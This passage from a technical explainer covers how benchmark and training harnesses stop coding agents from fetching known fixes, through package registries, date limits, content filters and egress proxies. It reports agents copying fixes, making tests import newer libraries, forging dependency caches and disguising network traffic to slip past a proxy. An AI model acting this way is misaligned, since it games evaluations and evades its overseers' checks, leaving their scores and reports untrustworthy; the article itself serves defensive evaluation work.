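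Both changes took effect together, so the result does not show how much blocking GitHub achieved by itself. The audit checked for the solution's commit identifier and for later commits, so it could have missed a copy that had neither. But a company's own product is unlikely to have copies in Linux distributions, public mailing lists or benchmark datasets, so an agent that can't reach GitHub probably can't find the fix anywhere else. Django's code, by contrast, is in so many places that a tester who blocks GitHub still leaves many copies online.

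## Why do package registries carry the fix?

Blocking GitHub doesn't stop `pip install`, because pip downloads Python libraries from PyPI, a separate site. PyPI is a package registry, as are npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. Developers upload each release of a library to the registry, which normally keeps old releases, so a user can still install a version from ten years ago. Python and Rust packages usually contain the library's source code. JavaScript packages sometimes contain only compressed code, which is harder to read.

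Once the developers release a bug fix, anyone who installs the latest version gets the repaired code. An agent that has to repair version 2.3 of a library can install version 2.4 in another folder and compare the two. The comparison also shows every other change in the release, so the fix is harder to pick out than in the pull request, but the bug report often indicates which function to look at.

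Both steps occurred while MiMo-V2.6 was in training. One agent had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest that broke imports on Windows. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the agent installed pytest 5.4.3 and read the source. Another agent, working on the documentation tool Sphinx, guessed that the bug was "likely fixed in later versions" and ran `pip index versions sphinx` to list them. The list gave the agent version numbers to try, though it didn't contain the fix itself.

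In some benchmarks, a library's next release contains the entire answer. *SWE-Chain* (2026) has agents upgrade a library from one released version to the next, and its tasks come from successive releases on PyPI or GitHub. An agent that installs the next version has all the code it was supposed to write.

### CAISI's two cases

OpenAI's o3 could look up the two fixes mentioned earlier because CAISI had left internet access on for package installation. CAISI found that o3 sometimes requested the latest version of the library from GitHub and sometimes installed it with pip and read the source. This happened in two of 498 tasks, or 0.4% of o3's runs. Hamin and Edelman put the rate across all models at 0.1% of logs and call this a lower bound. The count of two combines GitHub and package managers, so it's unclear how many of the lookups went through a registry.

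CAISI also saw o3 install a newer version and try to make the tests import it instead of the code under repair. One method was to add a `sitecustomize.py` file, which Python runs at startup. This never worked, but if it had, the agent could have passed the tests without changing the faulty code.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI later decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline, even though installing packages had been the agents' most common use of the internet. Its cybersecurity evaluations still allow package installation and access to a few approved domains. CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other testers had been running SWE-bench Verified offline, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

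Agents also used package managers to get source code in *ProgramBench* (2026), where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. In one experiment, agents had internet access but were forbidden to look up the original source. A panel of nine model judges flagged violations on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, most of the violations were source lookups. Some agents cloned the project from GitHub, and others got the source through package managers with commands such as `cargo install`, `go get` or `apt-get source`.

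The study gives no separate rate for package managers, but it describes more capable models using them to get around the instructions. The researchers eventually blocked the internet altogether, partly because the judges often disagreed. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 looked in the Rust package manager's local cache and read the source of several libraries that the original program used. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. Programmers read the source of their dependencies all the time, so opening the cache is weak evidence of cheating, and an auditor has to check which package the agent opened.

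### Why an allowlist of registries leaves this route open

Cursor's strict harness left package registries open, and Jain mentions no limit on package versions, so an agent could apparently install the release that contains the fix. The strict scores may therefore include some copied fixes. Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control.

Every registry on the allowlist can add another copy of the fix. A sandbox for a Django bug might need Ubuntu's package archive for system libraries, and that archive also has Django. Content delivery networks such as jsDelivr and unpkg serve individual files from npm packages, at addresses that contain the package name and version. If a tester allows one of them because a web application loads its scripts from there, the agent can read a fixed file without installing anything.

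For Go, the fix doesn't have to be in a release. Go's public module proxy, the server from which Go normally downloads libraries, also provides unreleased commits, each identified by a pseudo-version made from the commit's time and identifier. *Avalon-M1* reports that the agent could therefore download every later commit of the task's repository. Forks under other owners' names had the same version tags. The sandbox's developers responded by blocking every module path that belonged to the repository or its forks, and they placed these blocks before the rule that allows Go packages. The agent could still download any fork missing from their list.

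### Installing everything beforehand

A tester can avoid the registry by installing all dependencies when building the image and closing the network before the agent starts. In the locked setup that Dan and colleagues built, projects get their dependencies from a cache in the image. One image lacked a Go module, so the harness now fetches it during grading, after the agent has finished.

Testers usually also pin the dependencies, recording the exact version of each one. Without pins, rebuilding the image a year later could bring in newer libraries that break the old code. *SWE-Chain* pins the Python interpreter and the dependencies that its versions share. But a pin only determines which version the installer fetches by default, so an agent that can still reach the registry can request any other version.

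The image can also contain the answer. Installing a project may put a second copy of its code in Python's library folder, and building it can leave more copies behind. In one of *Maco-RL*'s training environments, a model copied a missing implementation from `build/lib`, a folder of build output. *Maco-RL* then removed both the build output and the installed copies of the target projects from its images. *MiMo-V2.6* also clears caches that might contain the solution, but keeps the third-party libraries needed to rebuild the project offline.

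If the target is a popular library, the sandbox may already contain a fixed copy of it inside another package. For example, pip bundles a copy of Requests, a library for making web requests, and SWE-bench has tasks based on old Requests bugs. If the sandbox has a recent pip, the repaired Requests code may be on disk, where the agent can read it with the network off.

Dan and colleagues found that when the network was closed, some agents edited the Go module cache or ran a local server that supplied a made-up version of a module. Either tactic can affect tests run in the same sandbox without showing up in the agent's patch. The harness therefore applies the patch to a fresh container and runs the tests there.

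Nobody can predict every package an agent will want, such as a debugging tool or a test plugin, and some tasks don't work offline. Testers may therefore prefer to keep a registry open and restrict what it offers.

### Limiting versions by date

If the registry offers only releases from before the task's date, the agent can install what a programmer could have installed at the time. The Python installers uv and pip can apply this cutoff with `--exclude-newer` and `--uploaded-prior-to`, respectively (Choy, 2026, *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip*). npm's equivalent is `--before`.

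The tester also has to choose the date. Willison's *uv pip install --exclude-newer example* shows a command that sets uv's limit to the date of the repository's latest commit. This works if the sandbox still has the project's history up to the bug. But some harnesses, including Cursor's, replace the history with a single new commit. The latest commit then dates from when the harness set up the sandbox, so the limit would let through years of later releases. It's safer to take the date from the benchmark's records.

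An agent with a shell can leave the option out or download a package directly with `curl`. Liu and colleagues enforce their restrictions in the network because the agent can also see and unset proxy settings. For a date limit, this means blocking the public index and running a private one (a registry the tester controls) that offers only the older releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network layer that can redirect registry requests to internal mirrors or selected snapshots, so an ordinary `pip install` gets whatever the mirror or snapshot contains.

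The private index has to replace PyPI, because adding it as a second source leaves PyPI available. When pip has an extra index, it checks both and installs the higher version. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents through setup instructions, a malicious index offered a fake pytest numbered 99.0.0, and pip chose it over the real one. In a benchmark, pip would likewise skip the old release on the private index and install the fixed one from PyPI.

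Date options also depend on the index providing each file's upload time. Choy explains that Artifactory, a widely used private index server, provides it only if a particular setting is on. On the forum for ProGet, a competing product, a customer reported that uv tried to use packages newer than the date limit. The customer suspected that ProGet's responses lacked the upload time, and an engineer said that the 2026 version should have fixed this. A tester can check for this problem by requesting a release newer than the limit allows.

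Until July 2026, developers could add files to a PyPI release years after it came out. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the 14-day limit protects old releases from attackers who steal a project's publishing credentials. Filtering files by their release's original date could let in a file added much later. Filtering by each file's upload time prevents this, but it also blocks harmless late additions, such as a build of an old version for a newer Python.

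### A bug with three releases

Suppose the developers of a project called `forms` merged a fix on 10 April 2019 and released it in version 2.4.0 in May. In June they backported it to the older 2.3 series for users who had not upgraded. The table shows which releases an agent could install under three rules.

| Release | Uploaded in 2019 | Contains the fix | Only versions below 2.4 | Only uploads up to 9 April | Only uploads up to 31 May |
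|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 | 15 January | no | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2.4.0 | 20 May | yes | refused | refused | allowed |
| 2.3.1 | 3 June | yes | allowed | refused | refused |

If the task is based on the original fix, the sandbox contains the code as it stood on 9 April. A date limit set to that day blocks both releases that contain the fix, but the version rule allows the backport, 2.3.1, because its number is lower than that of the first fixed release.

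The date limit fails if the benchmark's makers build the task from the backport instead. The sandbox then contains the 2.3 code from 31 May, just before the developers applied the fix to the 2.3 series. By then, version 2.4.0 had been on PyPI for 11 days, so a limit set to the task's date allows it. The tester would have to notice that the task is a backport and move the limit back to 9 April.

A renamed package can cause the same problem. If a user had published a repaired version as `forms-patched` in March 2019 instead of waiting for a fix, it would pass every date limit in the table. Another library released that month would also pass if it included a vendored copy of `forms` that the library's developers had repaired.

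The limit blocks renamed and vendored copies from after the task's date if it covers the packages that contain them. But a tester might apply it only to `forms`, so that the agent can use current versions of everything else. The agent could then install a recent library that includes the repaired `forms` code.

### Excluding the package by name

A tester can also block every download of `forms`. The agent already has the project's code in the sandbox, so it seldom needs another copy. This rule blocks all three releases and works for the backport task without any dates. For PyPI, it has to cover both the site that lists the releases and the separate host that stores the files.

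Excluding a package can break the installation of others. A pytest plugin, for example, requires pytest, and pip will try to download pytest unless the sandbox already has a version that meets the plugin's requirements. The tester can check for this by installing a few common plugins with the rule in place.

Blocking the package by name doesn't catch `forms-patched` or a vendored copy, but a date limit on all other packages blocks any published after the task's date. If the private index applies both rules and no other registry is reachable, the agent can download the fix only if someone published it under another name before that date.

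## Can a filter recognise the answer itself?

A copied page has a new address but mostly the same wording, so a filter could ignore the address and compare each page with the material the agent must not see. The tester already has this material because the harness needs it for grading.

Searching for the answer itself is a poor way to filter pages for a research question, because an answer such as "Vienna" or "1987" appears on many harmless pages, including the one the agent is supposed to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions that used the first 150 characters of each as the query and checked extracts from the top five results. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions, but only 13.8% met the study's two conditions for contamination, which are meant to exclude pages that are merely related.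 Another 40.7% shared some wording with the results, so a looser rule would have flagged more than half of the questions.

A filter therefore has to look for the question in research tasks, ideally with the answer next to it, and for the repaired code in bug-fix tasks.

### Exact hashes

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Identical files always have identical hashes. Git's identifiers, described earlier, are hashes too. The file's name is not part of the calculation, according to SWHID's *Core identifiers*, so renaming a file does not change its hash. A tester can hash the repaired files from the project's own repository and block any download with a matching hash, whether it comes from a fork, a mirror or another project's vendored copy.

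False alarms are very rare. They come mainly from trivial files, such as the empty `__init__.py` in many Python projects, which the tester should leave off the list.

Exact hashes are also easy to defeat, usually by accident. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its standard for hash functions that any change to a message will almost certainly change its hash. Adding a space is enough, and so is converting line endings for Windows. A package archive compresses its files, so the filter has to unpack it before hashing them. A web page that displays the code adds markup around it.

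Later edits cause the same problem. Developers keep working on a file after they fix a bug, so today's version has a different hash even though it still contains the fix. A tester with the full history can hash every later version of the file, but this misses versions edited in a fork or a Linux distribution.

An early study of the web suggests how much exact matching can miss. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder grouped more than 30 million pages crawled by the search engine AltaVista by similarity. About 12.3 million closely resembled at least one other page. Of these, 5.3 million were in groups of identical pages, and the other 7 million were in groups where at least some pages differed.

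### Comparing runs of words

To find copies that differ slightly, a filter can break each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. Broder's example uses the sentences "a rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The first has three different three-word shingles ("a rose is", "rose is a" and "is a rose"). The second has seven, including those three.

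Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here it is 3/7, or about 43%. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no shingle in common score 0.

Computing this for every pair in a large collection is slow. In *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, Leskovec (2025) calculates that comparing a million documents with each other would take about five days at a million comparisons per second. Broder's MinHash method replaces each document's set of shingles with a short list of numbers. Each number is the smallest value that a hash function assigns to any shingle in the document.

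Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J. Of all the shingles that occur in either document, a share J occur in both, and each shingle is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the shingle with the smallest number is in both documents, their smallest numbers agree; otherwise they differ. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each document 100 numbers, and the proportion that agree estimates J.

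A further step, called banding, avoids comparing most pairs at all. Leskovec splits the 100 numbers into *b* = 20 bands of *r* = 5 numbers each. The program examines a pair only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. For two documents with similarity *s*, a given band agrees with probability *s*ʳ, and all *b* bands disagree with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ. The program therefore finds the pair with probability

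1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

The table gives this probability for Leskovec's setting and for that of *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which uses 14 bands of eight numbers to remove near-duplicates from training data.

| Similarity *s* | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |

Longer bands cause fewer false alarms but miss more real copies. A tester screening millions of stored pages has to accept some such compromise, but a filter that checks pages as an agent opens them usually doesn't. If agents open 40 pages on each of 642 tasks, comparing every page with every task's material takes about 16.5 million comparisons. That is 16 seconds at Leskovec's speed, so banding would only add misses.

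### A short question on a long page

However, Jaccard similarity is the wrong measure for most leaked questions. Suppose a 60-word exam question appears in full on a 6,000-word forum page. If no five-word shingle repeats, the question has 56 of them and the page has 5,996. The page contains all 56, so J is 56/5,996, or about 0.9%. With 20 bands of five hashes, the chance of finding this pair is about one in 700 million.

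This follows from the definition. *Accurate Estimators for Improving Minwise Hashing and b-Bit Minwise Hashing* (2011) points out that if one set is at most a fifth the size of another, their similarity must be small even when the larger set contains nearly all of the smaller one. *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) notes that for plagiarism, it usually doesn't matter whether the copied text came from a long document or a short one. The length of the document containing a leaked question usually doesn't matter either.

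Containment, which Broder defined along with similarity, solves this problem by dividing by the size of the question alone:

C = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For the forum page, C is 56/56, or 100%. The filter should count the shingles directly rather than estimate C from a small sample, because Broder warns that such estimates are unreliable when a very short text is inside a much longer one.

High containment can still be a coincidence. All three shingles of the first rose sentence are in the second, so C is 100%, although the second sentence does not contain the first. With four-word shingles, C drops to one third. Longer shingles are more distinctive, but changing one word also alters more of them. If somebody changes every fifth word of the exam question, 80% of the words stay the same, but every five-word shingle contains a changed word, so C falls to zero.

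Common phrases also cause false matches, since thousands of medical questions end with "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis". The tool that *Olmo 3* (2025) uses to remove test questions from a language model's training data therefore gives rare word sequences more weight. It scores the answer and any accompanying passage only if enough of the question matches.

*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) also uses the order of the matches. In a real copy, the shared shingles appear in the same order and at roughly the same distances apart as in the original, so the method looks for chains of such matches. The researchers tested it on 1,000 copied passages and 1,000 lookalikes from each of three collections. The copied passages were about half a page long, with small edits and unrelated text around them. The lookalikes were documents they had reordered and paraphrased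 until no shared passage was longer than a sentence or two.

The table gives the probability that a method scores a random copied passage above a random lookalike. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Wikipedia | Research papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash with banding | 0.357 | 0.279 | 0.691 |
| Number of shared shingles (sampled) | 0.748 | 0.364 | 0.831 |
| Chains of matches | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

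MinHash often did worse than guessing because Olsen and colleagues deliberately made the lookalikes resemble whole documents. The near-perfect result for chains applies to passages of about half a page, and many test questions are much shorter. The researchers were also concerned with copyright, so a method scores better on their test if it ignores paraphrases, whereas a paraphrased benchmark question with its answer is still a leak.

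### A fix in a file the agent already has

Bug fixes are hard to filter because the repaired file is a near-duplicate of the faulty file already in the sandbox. Suppose `fields.py` in the invented project `forms` has 2,000 words and symbols, and the fix replaces one line containing eight of them. If each version is split into five-item shingles (overlapping runs of five consecutive words or symbols), each has 1,996, of which they share 1,984. Their Jaccard similarity is 1,984/2,008, or 98.8%.

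A filter that blocks everything at least 80% similar to the repaired file therefore also blocks the faulty one. That does little harm if the agent is only downloading another copy of the file it already has. But it can stop the agent from installing an unrelated library that includes an old copy of `forms`.

The filter can avoid this by looking only for shingles that are in the repaired version but not the faulty one, of which there are 12 in this example. Four lie entirely within the new line, and if that line is something like `if value is None: return default`, they occur in many unrelated programs. The other eight also include some of the neighbouring code. They are more distinctive, but a copy of the fix won't contain them if the neighbouring lines are different, as they may be in a backport. If the fix only deletes a line, it creates just four new shingles, which span the point where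 the line was removed.

A fix that adds 50 lines gives the filter far more text to match, but the same fix can be displayed in different ways. A pull request page shows old and new lines together, with a plus or minus sign in front of each, and an email reply may put another symbol before every line. The filter has to remove these marks before comparing the code.

### Rewording, translation and images

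All these methods depend on shared wording. A bug's discussion page may explain in one sentence that the form reads the default value too late, which can be enough for the agent to write the fix. That sentence shares no shingles with the code.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that can match text even when words have been substituted, inserted or deleted. The paper lists 36 examples of possible benchmark contamination that only this softer search flagged. After manual checks, several were classed as semantic contamination, meaning that the text expressed the same content in different words.

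A translated question has almost no shingles in common with the original. A screenshot has none until a program converts the image to text, which can introduce errors. An agent that reads images and several languages can use both. Olsen and colleagues say their method is not intended for translations or extensive rewriting.

A filter could instead compare meanings by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. Olsen and colleagues tried a version of this on Wikipedia, and it scored 0.000, ranking nearly every lookalike above every real copy. Their test was designed to mislead such methods, but a benchmark filter would face a similar problem, because the pages closest in meaning to a question include the legitimate sources for its answer.

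A language model that reads both texts can make finer distinctions. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared two ways to check whether a multiple-choice question was already online. Searching the web and having a model judge the results was significantly more accurate than looking for the exact wording in large text collections.

### Canary strings

A filter can also block any page that contains a benchmark's canary string, the marker that helps AI developers keep test material out of training data. This takes one rule, works at any address and wrongly blocks hardly any pages except those that discuss the marker.

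Filtering by a marker works only if everyone who copies the material also copies the marker, and Han and colleagues found many copies on Hugging Face without it. People who quote a single question in a forum have no reason to include the marker.

Canary strings don't help a filter recognise upstream fixes. The developers who fixed Django years ago had no reason to include a canary string, because they weren't writing a benchmark, and nobody can now add one to every existing copy of their code.

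### How accurate are the detectors in use?

Wang and colleagues combined two methods in their audit of medical questions. To detect a question's wording on a page, they found the longest unbroken piece of text that the two shared and divided its length by the question's length. This is stricter than containment, because changing one word in the middle of a 60-word question roughly halves the score but leaves 51 of the 56 shingles intact. To detect a leaked answer, they gave the question, the correct answer and the page's contents to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

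People checked the model's judgements on two tests. For the first 160 Medbullets questions, they looked for leaks themselves. The model had found 83.3% of those leaks (its recall), and every leak it reported was real (100% precision). On MedQA, they checked only the turns the model had flagged, so recall couldn't be measured. Precision was 94.85%, or about 37 of 39 flagged turns.

The Medbullets figures rest on very few cases. The model flagged only ten turns in the entire test, so a recall of 83.3% means it found at most ten of 12 leaks, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Wang and colleagues also told the model to ignore questions that were merely similar, so the recall does not cover paraphrased copies.

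SWE-bench's word-for-word check is much simpler and looks at the submitted patches instead of the web pages. It compares whole blocks of code, including the unchanged lines around each edit, so an agent can escape the check by copying the fix and also changing a nearby line.

On SWE-bench Verified, the match rate averaged 6.7%, and the highest normal rate was 13%. On the full benchmark, the average was 2.45%. SWE-bench's maintainers plan to ask for an explanation when the rate exceeds 20%. That threshold would flag an agent that copied nearly half of its fixes, as one did on SWE-Bench Pro, but it would miss the two lookups that CAISI confirmed for o3, because two extra matches in 498 tasks barely change the rate.

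The only suspicious submission so far, from an agent called Honeycomb, matched on 78.7% of tasks. Its file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, and on the 500 tasks that counted, the match rate was 3.2%. SWE-bench concluded that somebody had probably uploaded the wrong file, which included reference solutions.

In *DOGBENCH*, Liu and colleagues used an overlap detector to compare the agents' documentation with the text the developers had published. They reviewed every alert the detector retained and judged all of them false. This is weak evidence against the detector, because the agents in the final benchmark had no network access except to the model provider, so there was probably hardly any copying to find. Even without copying, two people who document the same new setting will use many of the same words. In the earlier pilot with web access, where 31% of runs had retrieved the source,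 the same detector might well have produced many correct alerts.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends on how common leaks are as well as on the filter itself. Suppose agents open 40 pages on each of 642 tasks, the number in the benchmark that Dan and colleagues repaired. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless pages would make about 26 wrong blocks across those 25,680 pages.

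The table assumes that each affected task has one page with the answer and that the filter catches 83.3% of such pages.

| Tasks with a leaked page | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.5%) | 2 or 3 | 26 | 9% |
| 32 (5%) | 27 | 26 | 51% |
| 366 (57%) | 305 | 25 | 92% |

The same filter's flags are therefore almost always correct for an agent that constantly looks up answers and almost always wrong for one that rarely does.

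The 26 wrong blocks would affect at most 26 tasks, or 4% of the benchmark. Most would probably do no harm, because the agent can often find the same fact on another page. But the pages most likely to be wrongly blocked are those that share wording with the question, and these may be the most useful.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a false-alarm rate below 0.1% is possible. Their model wrongly flagged about two of roughly 8,300 turns on MedQA. At that rate, 25,680 pages would produce about six false alarms. The comparison is loose, since a turn is not the same as a page and some turns open no page.

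A tester can also run a containment test, which takes little compute, and then have a model read only the pages it flags. If the test wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and the model wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.02%, or about five pages. But the combination misses every leak that either check misses, including paraphrases that get past the containment test.

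### Blocking a page or checking the log

The filter has to check a page before the agent reads it. This is easy in a page reader that the tester runs, because the tool already has the text. For downloads from the shell, the filter needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic. It can't screen the results of a search that the model's provider runs. The filter also has to run outside the sandbox, because otherwise the agent could read its list of questions and answers.

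Checking after the run requires only the logs. The tester can use slower methods and have people review the alarms. A false alarm takes a few minutes to review but doesn't change what the agent could do. Han and colleagues recommend searching retrieved content for the exact test questions and having both models and people audit the trajectories.

However, logs can be incomplete. If an agent saves a page to disk and prints three lines of it, the log may contain only those three lines. Commercial research agents often reveal even less. For these, Wang and colleagues had only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited addresses, so they matched the questions against the visited pages and confirmed the leaks by hand. A page can change or disappear between the run and the check.

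In training, the check has to finish before the algorithm uses the reward, and there are far more pages to check. If each of the 25,600 rollouts in the earlier training example opened 40 pages, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Few teams would review that many by hand. If the harness automatically gave flagged rollouts no reward, it would penalise some honest solutions as well as copied ones.

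## What does an egress proxy stop, and what does it leave open?

URL filters and content filters let a request through unless it matches something the tester has listed. An egress proxy is a server that all of the sandbox's outgoing traffic has to pass through, and it usually refuses every destination except those on an allowlist. The tester doesn't have to find the forks, mirrors and pastes of a fix, because the proxy refuses them along with the rest of the web.

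The rule also applies to every program in the sandbox, including `git`, `pip` and any script the agent writes. Even a script that hides an address from a command filter has to connect to a host, and the proxy checks that host.

A network rule that works as a blocklist has the same gaps as any other blocklist. In VulnBump, for example, Pasiunaite and colleagues blocked GitHub and its known mirrors but left the rest of the web open, so agents could still reach migration guides on other sites, as well as any copies of a fix hosted there.

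### Why proxy settings alone enforce nothing

The harness usually points programs to a proxy by setting an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to the proxy's address. Programs like `curl`, `git` and `pip` read the variable and send their requests there, but some programs ignore it, and an agent with a shell can clear it. If the sandbox also has an ordinary internet connection, a request to GitHub can then bypass the proxy. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu et al.) notes that configuring a proxy provides connectivity but doesn't contain the agent.

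The tester therefore has to close every other route. One way is to attach the sandbox to an internal network with no internet connection. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the agent's network leads only to a server that forwards requests to the model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, instead uses a firewall rule that rejects any traffic bypassing the proxy, including traffic from programs that the agent's own programs start.

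That firewall rule applies to the agent's user account, so it works only if the agent can't switch to another account. *Avalon-M1* gives its agents administrator rights in their sandbox, and they can rewrite almost any file there. It therefore puts the rules in the proxy and in the surrounding cluster's network policy, where nothing inside the sandbox can change them.

A missing rule is easy to overlook because a sandbox with open internet access works normally. Liu and colleagues make every sandbox test its network at startup by trying to connect to three addresses that cloud providers use to give machines their configuration and credentials. If any of them responds, the rollout fails before the agent can use the open connection.

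This check is easy to run but indirect. A faulty policy that blocked those three addresses and left GitHub open would pass, and on a machine outside a commercial cloud, the addresses might not respond even without a policy. A tester could also request a page from a code host, which should fail, and a reply from the model, which should succeed. *Permission Denied* also runs its checks before the agent starts, so a badly configured sandbox never counts as a failure by the agent.

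### Proxies that read hosts and proxies that read pages

A host-level proxy leaves the traffic encrypted, so it can read the host name of an HTTPS connection but not the path. It can't simply trust that name, because a program in the sandbox supplies it. The program might ask the proxy for an allowed host and then name a different one when it sets up the encryption. This can work if the same servers host both sites, as is often the case on content delivery networks. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, requires the two names to match. It also refuses connections that encrypt the name, and looks up each host's address itself so that an allowed name can't lead to an internal machine.

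Agents sometimes disguise their traffic. When Dan and colleagues tested a Gemini model on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent made a request to Go's module proxy look like traffic to the model's own address, but the harness refused it.

Even with these checks, allowing a host gives the agent access to the whole site. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes this as a gap between what the rule covers and what the task needs. SplitBench, the paper's framework for grading coding agents, uses a host-level proxy, so an agent can still read a published solution on an allowed site. Rules for individual requests would narrow the gap, but the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to apply them.

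The proxy in *Avalon-M1* decrypts traffic. The developers built the proxy after removing the later version history from their training tasks. In one audit after that removal, agents in 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks fetched the repository or the pull request from GitHub instead. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

Each sandbox has its own ordered list of rules on hosts, paths and methods (whether a program wants to fetch or send something). For the invented project `forms`, a list that allows other Python packages might be:

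1. Refuse any path on PyPI's two hosts that contains `/forms/` or `/forms-`.
2. Allow PyPI's two hosts.
3. Refuse everything else.

If the proxy applies the first rule that matches, swapping the first two rules would let the agent download `forms`, because the proxy would never reach the rule that refuses it. A rule on the HTTP method can also allow downloads from a host but refuse uploads, which makes it harder for an agent to leave notes there for a later run.

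The table compares these two kinds of proxy with a filter in a page reader. It assumes that the page reader runs in the sandbox and that the tester has closed all other routes out of it.

| Where the agent looks for the fix | Page reader that blocks GitHub | Host-level proxy that allows PyPI | Decrypting proxy with the rules above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request, through the page reader | refused | refused | refused |
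| Pull request, from the shell | open | refused | refused |
| Paste site | open | refused | refused |
| Fixed release of `forms` on PyPI | open | open | refused |
| Search run by the model's provider | open | open | open |
| File already in the image | open | open | open |

A decrypting proxy can also filter downloads by content, since it has the text of every page. It takes more work to set up because every program has to trust the proxy's certificate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes installing the certificate in the operating system's list of trusted authorities and in the separate lists that some programming languages keep, then configuring common package managers to use it. If the tester misses one of these lists, programs that rely on it can't connect even to allowed hosts, and the agent may fail as a result.

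If a proxy refuses a request by silently dropping the connection, the program may wait a long time, which uses up the agent's time limit. The *Avalon-M1* proxy instead immediately returns an error with the reason. It also has an audit mode that records what a policy would refuse without blocking anything, so a tester can see which legitimate requests a new rule would block.

### Three harnesses for old bugs

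Cursor, *Arctic-SWE* and SWE-Bench Pro V2 all close off the version history and the open web, but allow different amounts of network access.

| Harness | What the agent can reach | Version history |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's strict harness | package registries | replaced with a single commit, restored for scoring |
| *Arctic-SWE* | a package proxy and a tunnel to the training system | pruned before the agent starts |
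| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | the model | later fixes removed from the images |

Cursor's harness leaves the most open. Jain describes a proxy that allows access only to package registries. The agent can therefore still install a library or testing tool missing from the image, and perhaps the release that contains the fix. The harness restores the original version history for scoring so that the tests run as usual.

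*Arctic-SWE* denies direct connections at the network layer. Its package proxy requires authentication and serves only the sandboxes, and a tunnel carries traffic between the sandbox and the training system. A tester could restrict package versions at that one proxy, though Liu and colleagues don't describe doing so. They close the same routes in training and in tests, so a model can't learn a shortcut in training that the tests then block.

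The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2 is the strictest. While the agent works, the sandbox can reach only the model's address. Dan and colleagues also turn off the web tools that the scaffolds run outside the sandbox. These restrictions prevent the agent from downloading a release that contains the fix, but also from downloading a debugging tool it lacks.

Both audits suggest that closing the network works. The locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2 prevented all the contact with code hosts that Dan and colleagues had seen with the network open. Liu and colleagues found no exploited leak in the 60 runs with both the network and the history closed, though a sample of that size is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

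### Different rules for setup, work and grading

A harness can open the network while only trusted code is running and close it before the agent starts. SWE-Bench Pro V2 opens the network during setup, allows only a connection to the model while the agent works, and reopens the network for grading because 32 tasks download dependencies during their tests.

The switch from the setup policy to the agent's policy has to cover connections and programs that are already running. A download server started during setup might keep its connection after the rules change. Before the agent's first command, *Avalon-M1* switches to the agent's policy and closes every connection opened under the old one. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which ran millions of code files with outside dependencies, lets the sandbox install packages through a proxy that allows only trusted registries. It then stops every process left from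 setup and removes network access entirely.

Opening the network for grading carries some risk, because the tests run code that the agent wrote. In principle, a patch could add a dependency that supplies the repaired code when the tests start. Dan and colleagues look for new dependencies that are missing from the image, among other signs of forgery. *Arctic-SWE*'s tests on SWE-Bench Pro use a proxy for dependencies during grading. SplitBench allows no network access where the tests run, so it cannot support tasks that need it.

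Closing the network can also lead agents to tamper with the sandbox. Some agents fabricated dependencies that they could not download. SWE-Bench Pro V2 therefore grades in a clean container. The harness stops the agent after 49 minutes, saves its changes to the project as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the image and runs the tests there. If this grade differs from the one in the agent's sandbox, the harness grades the patch in two more clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean-container results.

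The clean container discards everything outside the patch, which can include useful work, such as a program the agent installed that its solution needs. A forged library inside the patch survives, so Dan and colleagues also audit the patches.

A clean container still runs the agent's code alongside the tests, which usually contain the expected results. Houlamy and colleagues separate the two in SplitBench, where the container runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs, and a program outside the container compares them with the expected values. On identical files, SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The separation isn't complete, because most converted tasks from one of the two source benchmarks still accept the original test runner's report for older features.

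### Answers on allowed hosts

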